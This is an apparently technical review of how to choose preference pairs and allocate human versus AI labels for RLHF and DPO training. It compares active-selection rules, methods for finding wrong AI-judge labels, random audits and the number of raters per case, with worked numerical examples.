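Asghari and colleagues sent the rater the pairs their reward model was least certain about. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a study from ETH Zurich, compares nine ways of choosing pairs and introduces two that instead select pairs in which one response is much better than the other. Both methods draw on the Delta Learning Hypothesis, which holds that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is.

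For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models each write a response, and an epistemic network estimates every response's reward with a margin of uncertainty. Suppose four of the responses look like this:

| Response | Estimated reward | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | ±0.5 |
| B | 2.8 | ±0.5 |
| C | 1.0 | ±2.0 |
| D | −1.0 | ±0.3 |

Infomax picks B and C. Their reward difference could be from −0.7 to 4.3, so the chance that a rater prefers B to C could be from 33% to 99%. Double Thompson sampling mostly picks A and B, the two most likely to be the best response.

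DeltaUCB, one of the new rules, picks the pair of responses whose rewards could plausibly differ the most. It subtracts the bottom of one response's range from the top of the other's. For A and D that gives 3.5 − (−1.3) = 4.8, more than for any other pair. DRTS, or double reversed Thompson sampling, draws one plausible set of rewards and takes the best response in it, then draws another set and takes the worst. It usually pairs A or B with D, and occasionally with C, so its choices vary more than DeltaUCB's.

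A label comparing A and D isn't worth paying for if the goal is information gain, because the network already predicts at least a 96% chance that a rater will prefer A.

To test the rules, the team had an AI judge score each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average counted as preferred. For each rule, the team then trained a policy with DPO and a separate reward model on the resulting pairs, both starting from the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3. The prompts were the same for every rule.

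The table shows gains over the starting model. The policy column averages four benchmarks: maths word problems, precise instructions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers to open requests. The reward model column is RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. After measuring how much results varied by chance, the team set the threshold for a significant difference at 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the reward model.

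| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB clearly beat random selection in both columns. Infomax gave a worse policy than random selection, and its reward model's lead of 0.019 is just under the threshold. With the two new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave a better policy than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

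More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection in the policy results comes from AlpacaEval 2, where the policy gained 0.259 with DRTS and 0.077 with random selection. An AI judge scores that benchmark, so some of the lead may reflect preferences that AI judges share. Those preferences can't explain the whole lead, because DRTS was also ahead on the other three benchmarks, including maths (0.055 against 0.024).

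DeltaQwen takes one response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It uses no labels, yet it produced the best policy in the table, so a team using DPO on common tasks may not need to buy labels for large-gap pairs. But the reward model trained on DeltaQwen's pairs was far worse than one trained on random pairs, and its policies lost their advantage when the researchers replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, two related training methods. The researchers blame a lack of variety, since every pair compares the same two models. Random selection did much better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO, but only with large datasets, so DRTS and DeltaUCB remained ahead on small budgets.

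The new rules also beat the other practical methods on three more collections of prompts, the largest of which has 272,000 prompts. However, on Skywork, a collection curated for training reward models, the original preference pairs produced a better reward model than the newly chosen ones.

### Where random selection held its own

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection in online DPO, where the policy keeps writing new responses and learning from labels on them. The team trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 examples each of harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. The labels came from AI judges ranging from a small, weak reward model based on DeBERTa to OpenAI's GPT-5.

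With Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and a strong reward model as the judge, active and random selection both beat the starting policy in 50% to 60% of comparisons, with no significant difference between them. On harmlessness with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection consistently had the higher win rate, but active selection preserved more of the models' general ability on seven standard benchmarks.

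Active selection also made each cycle of selecting, labelling and training take about 20.2 times as long. Whether that matters depends on the price of a label. Suppose a cycle collects 100 labels and its computing costs $1 with random selection, and therefore about $20 with active selection. If an expert charges $2 per label, active selection recovers the extra $19 once it saves 10 of the 100 labels. If the labels come from an AI judge at one cent each, active selection can never recover the $19, because all 100 labels cost only $1.

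Active selection most clearly helped Gemma-2B, the most fragile of the models. When it was trained for harmlessness with random selection, its average accuracy on the standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 percentage points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, it rose by 0.1 points with the first judge and fell by 0.4 with the second. The drops under random selection had standard deviations of 15.9 and 14.1 points across runs, so random selection seems to have severely reduced accuracy in some runs and left it mostly intact in others. The differences were much smaller for stronger models. Win rates did not reveal such losses, since some policies trained with the weak judge won more than 90% of comparisons while losing over 10 points of accuracy.

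Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own responses are already such good training material that choosing among them adds little. But they tested only one rule, Active Preference Learning (APL), which has a weakness in how it ranks pairs. APL first selects the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, where the policy is least sure what to write. From those prompts, it takes the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, which DPO computes from how far the policy has moved since the start of training. At the start the policy hasn't moved, so every gap is zero and the second step can't rank the pairs. Later, a large gap shows only that the policy has already learned to favour one response, which may not be the better one.

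*Less is More* (2025) supports this doubt. It finds only a weak correlation between implicit gaps and the gaps that a separate reward model assigns to the same labelled pairs. Some pairs with a large positive implicit gap had a strongly negative gap under the reward model. APL and DRTS both look for large gaps, but APL measures the gap with the policy itself and compares responses from that same policy. DRTS uses a reward model trained on the judge's labels and has 30 different language models to choose from. The negative result for APL is therefore weak evidence about DRTS.

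Other rules for DPO use gradients, which describe how a label would change the policy's parameters. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), ActiveDPO uses gradients of the implicit reward to choose pairs, and alternates between choosing and training. In *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) consider both answers a rater could give and favour pairs whose expected effect on the policy is large relative to that effect's variability. The Sharpe ratio similarly compares an investment's return with its risk. Asghari and colleagues put the savings reported in earlier work on active selection for language models at two- to fivefold, which is more typical than the tenfold figures.

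### Near-ties or large gaps

These results leave a dispute about which pairs teach the most. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues for near-ties, pairs with only a small difference in reward. If the goal is a reward model that puts every pair in the right order, a pair whose order is already clear needs no more labels, even if the size of the difference is very uncertain. The selection rule scores each pair by its remaining uncertainty:

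remaining uncertainty = D − |d|

Here d is the estimated reward difference and D is the margin of error around it. A pair with d = 3 and D = 2 scores −1, because the true difference almost certainly lies between 1 and 5, which settles the order. A pair with d = 0.1 and D = 0.5 scores 0.4, because the true difference could have either sign. A rule based only on the margin of error would choose the first pair for labeling.

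The saving can be large in theory. Suppose that labels on one pair give no information about any other, and that every pair has a reward difference of 1 except one, which has a difference of ε. To order every pair correctly, a rule based only on the margin of error needs a number of labels proportional to N/ε², where N is the number of pairs. The near-tie rule needs a number proportional to N + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels for the first rule and 200 for the near-tie rule, ignoring constants and logarithms.

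The rule also did well on stored human labels from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Averaged over 50 runs, a linear reward model on frozen features predicted held-out labels more accurately when trained on cases chosen by this rule than on cases chosen at random, by D-optimal design or by three other rules. When the reward models picked the best of eight responses to new prompts, two AI judges also tended to score the picks of the model trained with this rule higher, although some of the differences could be due to chance.

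In a test on synthetic data, a rule that always picked the pair with the smallest estimated difference did much worse than random selection. Most of its labels went to a group of close pairs that all differed in nearly the same way, so they gave too little information about the other pairs. The near-tie rule avoids this by also using the margin of error of each estimated difference.

Its weak point is the pair on which people really are evenly split. The theory assumes that there are no exact ties. On such a pair the estimated difference stays near zero, so the remaining uncertainty shrinks with each label but never goes away, and the rule will eventually return to it. Even a slight preference takes many labels to establish. To be 95% confident which of two responses people prefer, using votes on that pair alone, a team needs about

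3.84 × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

labels, where p is the chance that a rater picks the preferred response. The last column of the table assumes that raters answer at random 30% of the time:

| Reward difference | Chance of picking the preferred response | Labels needed | Labels needed with careless raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,535 | 3,137 |
| 1 | 73% | 14 | 33 |
| 2 | 88% | 3 | 10 |

A reward model needs fewer labels than this on any one pair, because it also learns from similar pairs. But noisy raters weaken the case for choosing near-ties, because in the table carelessness adds about 1,600 to the number of labels needed for the closest pair and 7 for the clearest. With a perfectly consistent AI judge, one label would be enough to establish which response that judge prefers, even in the closest pair. The stored human labels in the Anthropic data are far from consistent, and the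 near-tie rule still beat random selection on them, so ordinary human noise does not cancel its benefit.

Training a policy with DPO gives a separate reason to prefer pairs with a large reward difference. At the start of training, the policy gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, so every label causes a correction of the same size, 0.5. If the better response is preferred with probability p, the average correction in the right direction is 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5. This is 0.025 for a reward difference of 0.1 and 0.38 for a difference of 2, so, other things being equal, a label on the second pair moves the policy about 15 times as far in the right direction on average.

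*ActiveUltraFeedback* likewise attributes the success of its large-gap rules to a less noisy training signal. The noise probably arises when two strong answers are close, because the judge's preference then depends on details that have little to do with the skills the benchmarks measure. Inconsistent raters can't be the main source, since the paper's AI judge scored each response separately and always preferred the higher score.

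Whether the team trains a reward model or a policy seems to matter more than the noise. Double Thompson sampling did best in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment but worse than random selection in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. It mostly selects pairs of strong responses. Those pairs suited the earlier experiment, where the reward model had to pick the best of 100 responses and so needed practice at telling strong ones apart. *ActiveUltraFeedback* trained a policy directly on the chosen pairs, and a policy learns little about what to avoid from two strong responses.

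The dispute is still unresolved for reward models. The near-tie rule and DeltaUCB have each beaten random selection, but neither test included the other rule, and the tests measured different things. A reward model must judge many close pairs correctly to predict held-out human labels, which probably favours training on near-ties. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*'s comparison, DeltaUCB beat infomax by 0.042, twice the threshold, so training on pairs with large gaps can also produce good reward models, provided the pairs are varied.

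Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, avoid choosing a side. They ask which comparisons would most improve the final DPO policy, allowing for the penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. Their objective implies that small errors in the rewards matter in proportion to how often the best possible policy would give each response:

shortfall ≈ (1 / 2β) × Σ π*(y) × (e(y) − ē)²

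Here π*(y) is the probability that the best policy gives response y, e(y) is the error in that response's implicit reward, and ē is the average error weighted by those probabilities. An error on a single response that the best policy would give half the time matters about 25 times as much as the same error on one it would give 1% of the time. So comparing two poor responses helps little, even if they are nearly tied.

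The paper's method chooses all the pairs before anyone labels them, which suits a team that sends a single batch to contractors. In DPO experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's data, it needed fewer labels than common ways of choosing pairs. The paper also proves matching upper and lower bounds on the shortfall, so no other way of choosing pairs in advance could do fundamentally better under its assumptions.

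Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, also combine the two views. They score a pair by how far the policy's implicit gap falls short of the reward model's gap. If the reward model's gap is 3 and the policy's is 0.5, the pair scores 2.5, and the policy can still learn from it. If both gaps are 3, the policy has nothing left to learn from the pair. It could never have learned much from a near-tie, where the reward model's gap is only 0.2. Training on high-scoring pairs produced better policies than choosing pairs by either gap alone. The score is reliable only if the reward model is accurate, so a team still needs good labels to train that model.

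A team that has a reward model can use both uncertain pairs and pairs with a large gap in predicted reward, because the policy can train on pairs that people haven't labelled. Asghari and colleagues' method collects labels on uncertain pairs to improve the reward model. It trains the policy on those pairs and on the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, which need no labels. This may be why a rule much like infomax worked well for them and badly in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where the policy learned only from the labelled pairs.

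*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) splits labelling between an AI judge and an ensemble of reward models, depending on the prompt. The policy writes 20 responses, and each reward model votes for the response it scores highest. If the votes are scattered, the judge labels a pair on which the reward models disagree. Otherwise, the ensemble labels the pair about which it is most confident, usually one with a large gap between the two responses. Only the judge's labels are used to update the ensemble, because training it on its own would reinforce its mistakes.

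AERO also discards near-ties, but only when every member gives one response a chance between 29% and 71%. It keeps a pair if the members confidently contradict each other, even if their average prediction is 50%. This filter removes the evenly split pairs that cause problems for the near-tie rule, but keeps the pairs that the reward model could learn from.

With policies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and up to 30,000 labels from the AI judge, AERO had a higher win rate than online DPO on randomly sampled pairs for most or all of training. However, AERO also trained its policy on labels from its ensemble, which the comparison doesn't count and the random baseline didn't have. Some of AERO's lead may therefore come from extra training data rather than from choosing better cases to label.

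## Sending people the cases an AI judge gets wrong

Many of the experiments so far used AI judges in place of human raters. A team can also combine the two by having an AI judge label every pair and asking people to check only the pairs where its label is probably wrong. How much work this saves people depends on how well the team can find those pairs without knowing the right answers.

One could rank the pairs by the judge's uncertainty score. In *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) instead looked for labels that don't fit the pattern of the judge's other labels.

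### How RLTHF finds suspect labels

The procedure has five steps:

1. An AI judge, here GPT-4o, labels every pair, guided by a short description of the task and of what makes a good response.
2. The team trains a reward model on the judge's labels.
3. For each pair, the team subtracts the reward of the response that the judge rejected from the reward of the one it chose. It then sorts the pairs by this margin.
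4. People label pairs near the low end.
5. The team trains a new reward model on a set in which each human label appears four times and the doubtful AI labels are missing. It then returns to step 3.

The ranking works because a reward model learns patterns that recur across many labels. Suppose the judge usually prefers summaries that include the writer's main question, but for one pair it chose the summary that leaves the question out. The reward model has learned the usual pattern, so it gives the other summary a higher reward and the margin is negative. A margin near zero means the pair gave the model little basis for a prediction. In the experiments, the AI's labels were correct less often when the margin was lower.

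The team sets its cut-offs at two points where the sorted margins change sharply, an upper one called the elbow and a lower one called the knee. If the elbow is at 2.0 and the knee at 0.5, the pairs go to the following places:

| Margin | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Above 2.0 | Keeps the AI's label |
| 0.5 to 2.0 | Keeps the AI's label in the upper part of the range and leaves out pairs in the lower part |
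| −2.0 to 0.5 | Sends pairs to people, starting from −2.0, until the round's budget runs out |
| Below −2.0 | Reverses the AI's label without asking anyone |

The limit of −2.0 is the elbow's value with the sign reversed. Pairs below it contradict the learned pattern as strongly as pairs above the elbow fit it, so the AI's label is very likely wrong and a human label would add little. The team leaves out much of the middle range in early rounds and less in later ones, when the labels are cleaner.

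All of this takes place on a random quarter of the data, and the final reward model then labels the whole dataset. Concentrating the human labels in that quarter means they could correct a larger share of its errors. HH-RLHF, the Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data, has 161,000 training pairs, so a quarter is about 40,000. If a quarter of GPT-4o's labels are wrong, as its accuracy suggests, about 10,000 of those pairs have wrong labels. People labelled 6% of the full dataset, or about 9,700 pairs, all in that quarter. That was almost enough to correct every error there if the ranking had been perfect. Spread over the full dataset, the same labels could have corrected at most a quarter of the errors. An eighth of the data was too small a sample, because the reward model was then trained on too little variety.

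### What the results measure

On HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6% with 6% of the human labels. On TL;DR, the Reddit summaries from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%.

These accuracies are too high for ordinary human labels. Raters usually agree with one another 60% to 75% of the time, and the reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted their own raters' choices 72% of the time. The reason, given in the appendix to *RLTHF*, is that Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all their stored human labels and reversed every label it contradicted. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They then treated the altered labels as the truth in all the experiments.

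After this step, every "human" label in the training data matches a reward model's prediction. The simulated rater is in effect a perfectly consistent AI judge that learned from people, so the accuracy figures mostly measure how well one reward model reproduces another's choices. If a model matches 89.6% of the altered labels and its mistakes are independent of the reversals, it would match 0.896 × 0.75 + 0.104 × 0.25, or about 70%, of the original labels, which is within the usual range.

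The researchers made the change because mistaken human labels also get low margins, so they get mixed in with the pairs that the AI found hard, and the method would then spread the mistakes. But a team with real raters can't avoid this problem. RLTHF sends people the hard pairs, on which they make the most mistakes, and then counts each of their labels four times. The experiments don't show how well RLTHF works when those labels contain mistakes.

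The researchers also trained policies with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each policy's responses with the starting model's, and the table shows the share of comparisons each policy won.

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly placed human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, after the reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |
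| All human, as originally recorded | 51.0% | 59.4% |

With 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. RLTHF's lead on HH-RLHF over the same number of human labels on randomly chosen examples is therefore clear, but its lead over the altered all-human labels is only just small enough to be due to chance. The last two rows suggest that many of the reversals corrected real mistakes, or at least moved the labels towards Claude's preferences.

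On HH-RLHF, each human label raised reward model accuracy 15.9 times as much with RLTHF as with random placement, and on TL;DR 5.3 times as much. Much of the larger gain must come from how RLTHF uses the labels in training, because better targeting can't explain all of it. When a quarter of the AI's labels are wrong, a randomly placed human label has a one in four chance of correcting an error, so perfect targeting would correct only four times as many errors.

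A test of the method's parts supports this. It started from the labels of a weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, and ran for five rounds:

| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, but no repetition or leaving out | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full RLTHF | 87.7% | 83.7% |

The human labels achieved almost nothing when they were not repeated and doubtful labels were kept, even though people had labelled a fifth of the pairs by then. The researchers think that the remaining wrong AI labels outweighed the corrections and made further errors harder to find. Dropping only the repetition slowed the gains in early rounds but did not stop them, so leaving out doubtful labels seems to matter more. Repeating each human label eight times was too much, especially in later rounds.

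A formula from Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, helps explain why a team loses so little by leaving labels out. If the AI gets a share ε of its labels wrong at random, then

effective number of labels = human labels + AI labels × (1 − 2ε)²

This assumes the human labels are correct and gives an upper limit on the value of the AI labels. If 10% of the AI labels are wrong, each is worth at most 0.64 of a human label. That limit falls to 0.25 if 25% are wrong and to 0.01 if 45% are wrong. Ten thousand AI labels from RLTHF's doubtful middle range, where the AI does little better than a coin toss, might therefore be worth no more than 100 human labels.

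Splitting the human labels over several rounds also raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points compared with collecting them all at once. The researchers saw no clear gain from very small batches and recommend about two rounds, which suits a team whose raters take days to respond.

### Cleaning millions of existing labels

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested a similar division of labour with real people. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources to find the ones worth training on. The pairs already had labels, many of them from AI judges.

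People first verified a small set of pairs. The team then trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones. Where the model did badly, the system fetched similar unverified pairs and sent them to a group of language models, which labelled them with similar human-verified pairs as examples. The number of pairs fetched depended on p, the probability the reward model gave to the response people had preferred. If p was 0.5 or less, the system fetched eight pairs. Otherwise it fetched 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9. After eight rounds, the team had about 1 million pairs and moved on to an automatic stage for the rest.

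In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise the reward model above its starting level. Adding curated pairs improved it steadily, and about 290,000 of them, or 1.8% of the collection, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The researchers also measured how much people contributed in the first round. The average score on the reward model tests rose by 0.1 points when language models alone filtered the new pairs, and by 2.3 points when people did. Showing the language models similar human-verified pairs added 0.9 points to what they achieved alone. Today's stronger judges might do better without such help.

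The size of the gain depended heavily on how the raters worked. The score rose by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 1.1 when they also had a description of the task and guidelines for the particular pair. It rose by 3.2 when they also followed a strict protocol and could use search engines, run code and consult AI assistants. The same raters labelled a different set of pairs under each condition, and the scores from the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4 gain may be noise. For the hard cases that an AI judge gets wrong, a quick human opinion may be hardly better than the label it replaces.

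### Second opinions from other AI models

A second AI model can also flag suspect labels. In Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), *ACT as Human*, GPT-4o sorted images and short texts into categories or answered questions about medical scans, and a checking model estimated the chance that each answer was wrong. Stored correct labels, standing in for human checks, then replaced the most suspect answers. In the training experiments, GPT-4o checked its own answers. On five of six datasets, small models trained on the corrected labels still came within 2 percentage points of models trained on all the correct labels. The simulated human checks covered 10% to 34% of the cases.

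The best checker was usually a different model from the one that did the labelling, although GPT-4o was often nearly as good at checking its own labels. Lin and colleagues recommend testing several models on a small set of human labels, then using the most accurate one to label and the second most accurate to check those labels. Their own budget was unrealistically well chosen because they set the number of checks equal to the number of errors, which a team starting from scratch wouldn't know.

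In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to order cases for review. They found that about 42% of the translations were wrong in each of two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic. The judge marked every translation as right, wrong or uncertain. A simulated reviewer that made no mistakes then checked the uncertain cases first, followed by those marked wrong and then those marked right. The first dataset reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer had checked 20% of the cases, and the second after 5%. In random order, the reviewer had to check 76% of the cases in each dataset to reach the same accuracy.

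The review order can't account for all of this gain. Checking 5% of the cases can raise accuracy by at most 5 points, but accuracy on the second dataset rose 32 points from 58%. The judge also rewrote every translation it didn't mark as right, and those rewrites must have supplied at least 27 of the 32 points. For preference pairs, the equivalent is to reverse the suspect label, as RLTHF does below its lower limit.

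*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used disagreement among six AI models from different companies to decide where two education experts should spend their time. The models sorted 6,595 remarks by maths tutors into 30 categories, following a set of written rules called a codebook. With p_c as the share of models that chose category c, the disagreement on a remark is

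D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ 6

The disagreement score is 0 if all six models agree, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if each picks a different category. Models from different companies disagreed much more than models from the same company. Telling a model to imitate a particular expert produced little variety.

The experts labelled 120 disputed remarks and gave their reasons, which took each of them under three hours. A language model then rewrote the codebook to match. On 4,032 other remarks that the experts had labelled earlier, the six models' combined answers were right 53.4% of the time with the original codebook, 57.8% with a version the same experts had refined by hand over six months, and 64.9% with the language model's version. The comparison somewhat favours the faster method, because the experts already had those six months of experience when they labelled the disputed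 remarks.

The form of the human input mattered here too. In the successful version, the experts judged each remark without seeing the models' answers. When they instead edited rules that the language model had drafted, accuracy never rose above 53.7%. It was 53.1% when the language model revised the rules without expert help.

### When the judge is confidently wrong

All these methods rely on signs that a label may be wrong, such as a low margin or disagreement between models. A judge that makes the same mistake every time produces no such sign. Suppose it always prefers confident answers to tax questions, even when they rely on last year's rules. The reward model in RLTHF learns this preference and gives these labels high margins, so the method keeps them as easy cases. Any correctly labeled pair in this group would look suspect.

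Similar errors got past the checks in several of these studies. Up to 3% of the translations that Brunello and colleagues' judge marked as right were wrong. In the tutoring study, He and colleagues grouped the categories by how much the models disagreed when using them. Even in the group with the least disagreement, the original codebook scored only 0.66 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed and mistaken labels. In the automatic stage of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, one filter keeps any existing label to which the reward model assigns a probability of more than 50%, without further review, so if the label and the model are both wrong, the error enters the training data.

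*COACT* trains a policy on maths and physics questions, and the policy answers each one eight times. If at least four or five of the answers agree, depending on the dataset, the method normally treats the most common answer as right and needs no outside label. It sends 300 cases for checking in each round, and 150 of these are the ones with the least agreement. The other 150 are chosen to find errors the policy makes consistently. They are questions on which its answers agree but which look unlike the questions it is known to have answered correctly.

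In the fourth round with Llama3-8B, between 82.6% and 87.3% of the unusual questions that CoAct picked had wrong answers, compared with 70.4% to 74.2% of the least consistent cases from the same group. GPT-5, which was given the correct answers, did the checking, so no people took part. These tasks also have a single right answer, which makes agreement easy to measure. Agreement would be much harder to define for open-ended writing, such as wedding toasts.

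On primary school maths problems, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 23.5% to 43.6% with CoAct and to 34.6% when the 300 cases were chosen at random. Most of the difference came from CoAct's extra training data, which consists of the policy's unchecked answers and new questions that the policy writes. Without that data, accuracy with CoAct's choice of cases reached only 36.4%. On harder competition problems, CoAct did worse than random selection for the first two rounds. The policy initially solved fewer than 5% of these problems, so its most common answer was usually wrong.

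CoAct can find confident errors only if they look unusual, and the tax questions in the example might look ordinary. A random audit can find errors that look ordinary, because the team draws cases at random from those the system rates as easy and has people check them.

Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs. The system flags 1,000 as doubtful, and the other 9,000 look easy. Without the team knowing it, the errors are distributed like this:

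| Group | Pairs | Wrong AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as doubtful | 1,000 | 400 |
| Easy, about tax | 600 | 360 |
| Easy, about anything else | 8,400 | 90 |

People check the flagged pairs and correct 400 labels. Another 450 wrong labels remain, though the team might think it has finished. Most of them train the policy to make the same mistake. The formula for the value of AI labels doesn't apply to them because it assumes that errors are random and partly cancel out.

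Now people also check 200 of the easy pairs, drawn at random. On average they find 10 wrong labels, an error rate of 5%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between 2.4% and 9%, or about 220 to 810 wrong labels among all the easy pairs. About 13 of the 200 pairs are about tax, and 8 of those have wrong labels, compared with 2 of the other 187. The team can then send the remaining tax pairs to people, who will find errors in 60% of them, compared with 40% of the flagged pairs.

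A small audit rules out only large problems. If people check n random cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 5% for 60 cases and 1.5% for 200. RLTHF includes such a check on fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, or at most about 160 for HH-RLHF. Xu and colleagues meant it to show whether the judge had badly misunderstood the task, and they found no such case. An audit of that size could easily miss a mistake confined to one rare topic.

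A team could in principle also use random checks to correct the training data as a whole, by weighting each checked case by one divided by its chance of selection. A case with a 1% chance would count 100 times. Lin and colleagues tried a version of this in which the chance of a check was proportional to the estimated chance of an error. On photographs of cars, the trained model was right only 11.5% of the time, because a few cases with enormous weights dominated its training. Checking only the most suspect cases gave 86.0%. The audit is therefore best used only as a measurement, to help the team decide where to send more people.

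The auditors also make mistakes. If they are wrong on 10% of the 200 easy pairs, they will dispute about 19 of the judge's 190 correct labels and 9 of its 10 wrong ones. Those 28 disputes would suggest an error rate of 14% when the true rate is 5%. Someone has to recheck the disputed pairs before the team counts them as the judge's errors.

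## How many raters each case needs

Having a second person judge a case costs about as much as having someone judge a new one, and RLHF teams usually choose the new case. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, had four labels for every preference pair but kept one at random to imitate typical RLHF data collection. Whether more raters per case are worth the money depends on how often raters make the same mistakes and on what the labels are for.

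### What a majority vote gains

Suppose each rater picks the better response 70% of the time, and one rater's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. A majority of three is right when all three raters are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

With five raters, the chances of five, four and three right answers add up to 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837. In general, if each rater is right with probability q, the majority of an odd number n is right with probability

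P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k), summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n.

| One rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 63.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.97% |

If each rater is right 70% of the time, the first two extra raters add 8.4 percentage points to the accuracy of the majority vote, and the next two add 5.3. On near-ties, where a rater might be right only 55% of the time, even eleven raters often choose the wrong response. Going from one rater to two shows which cases are in doubt but doesn't make the label more accurate. At 70%, two raters are both right 49% of the time and disagree 42% of the time. The team has to toss a coin when they disagree, so the label's accuracy is still 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.70.

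### When raters make the same mistakes

An average rater accuracy of 70% can come from a mixture of easy cases and cases where raters do no better than chance. If raters are right 90% of the time on half the cases and 50% of the time on the rest, a majority of three is right 73.6% of the time and a majority of five 74.6%, and adding more raters can't raise this above 75%.

Real mistakes cluster on particular cases. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann et al., 2025) studied 94 raters who answered yes/no questions about objects in driving images, such as whether a shape was a human being. Knowing which object a question was about was more useful for predicting whether an answer would differ from the majority's than knowing which rater was answering.

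The usual measure of this overlap is r, the correlation between two raters' errors on the same case. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are always identical. If one rater's error has variance s², the average of n ratings has an error variance of

(s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Independent raters would give s²/n, so n correlated raters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. At r = 0.3, five raters count as 5 / 2.2, or about 2.3. Ten count as 2.7 and a hundred as 3.3, and the total can never exceed 1/r.

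The formula is exact for averages but can overstate how much extra raters improve a majority vote. In the example with easy and hopeless cases, r is 0.19, so by the formula five raters are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones. A majority vote of three independent raters would be right 78% of the time, but a majority vote of the five is right only 74.6% of the time.

Adding raters does not reduce a bias they all share, whether their ratings are combined by averaging or by majority vote. If every rater scores flattering responses half a point too high, the average of a hundred scores is still about half a point too high.

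Experts can disagree systematically too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. They agreed least on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, where reliability (1 is perfect) was 0.087 for one expert and 0.223 for the average of three. If further experts resembled these three, it would take 25 experts in total to reach 0.7. The researchers traced the disagreement to different clinical frameworks, so even a reliable average would blend those frameworks and might match none of them.

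### More cases or more raters

A budget of 1,000 labels can pay for one label on each of 1,000 cases, five on each of 200, or fifty on each of 20. If the aim is an average over cases, such as how often people prefer a new model to an old one, the first option is best. With N cases and K raters per case, the variance of the estimate is

C / N + R / (N × K)

where C is the variance between cases and R is the variance between raters on the same case. The budget fixes N × K, so the second term is the same for every split, and the first is smallest when K is 1.

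Cases that are expensive to prepare should have more raters. If preparing a case costs as much as c labels, the best number of raters per case is √(c × R / C), where R is the variance between raters on the same case and C is the variance between cases. For example, if an expert's prompt costs as much as four labels and R is four times C, each prompt should have four raters.

Measuring the range of opinion on each case also takes more raters. If 60% of people find a comment toxic, the share among five raters is typically off by 22 percentage points, compared with 11 points among 20 raters and 5 among 100. Labelling other comments doesn't make the estimate for this one more precise.

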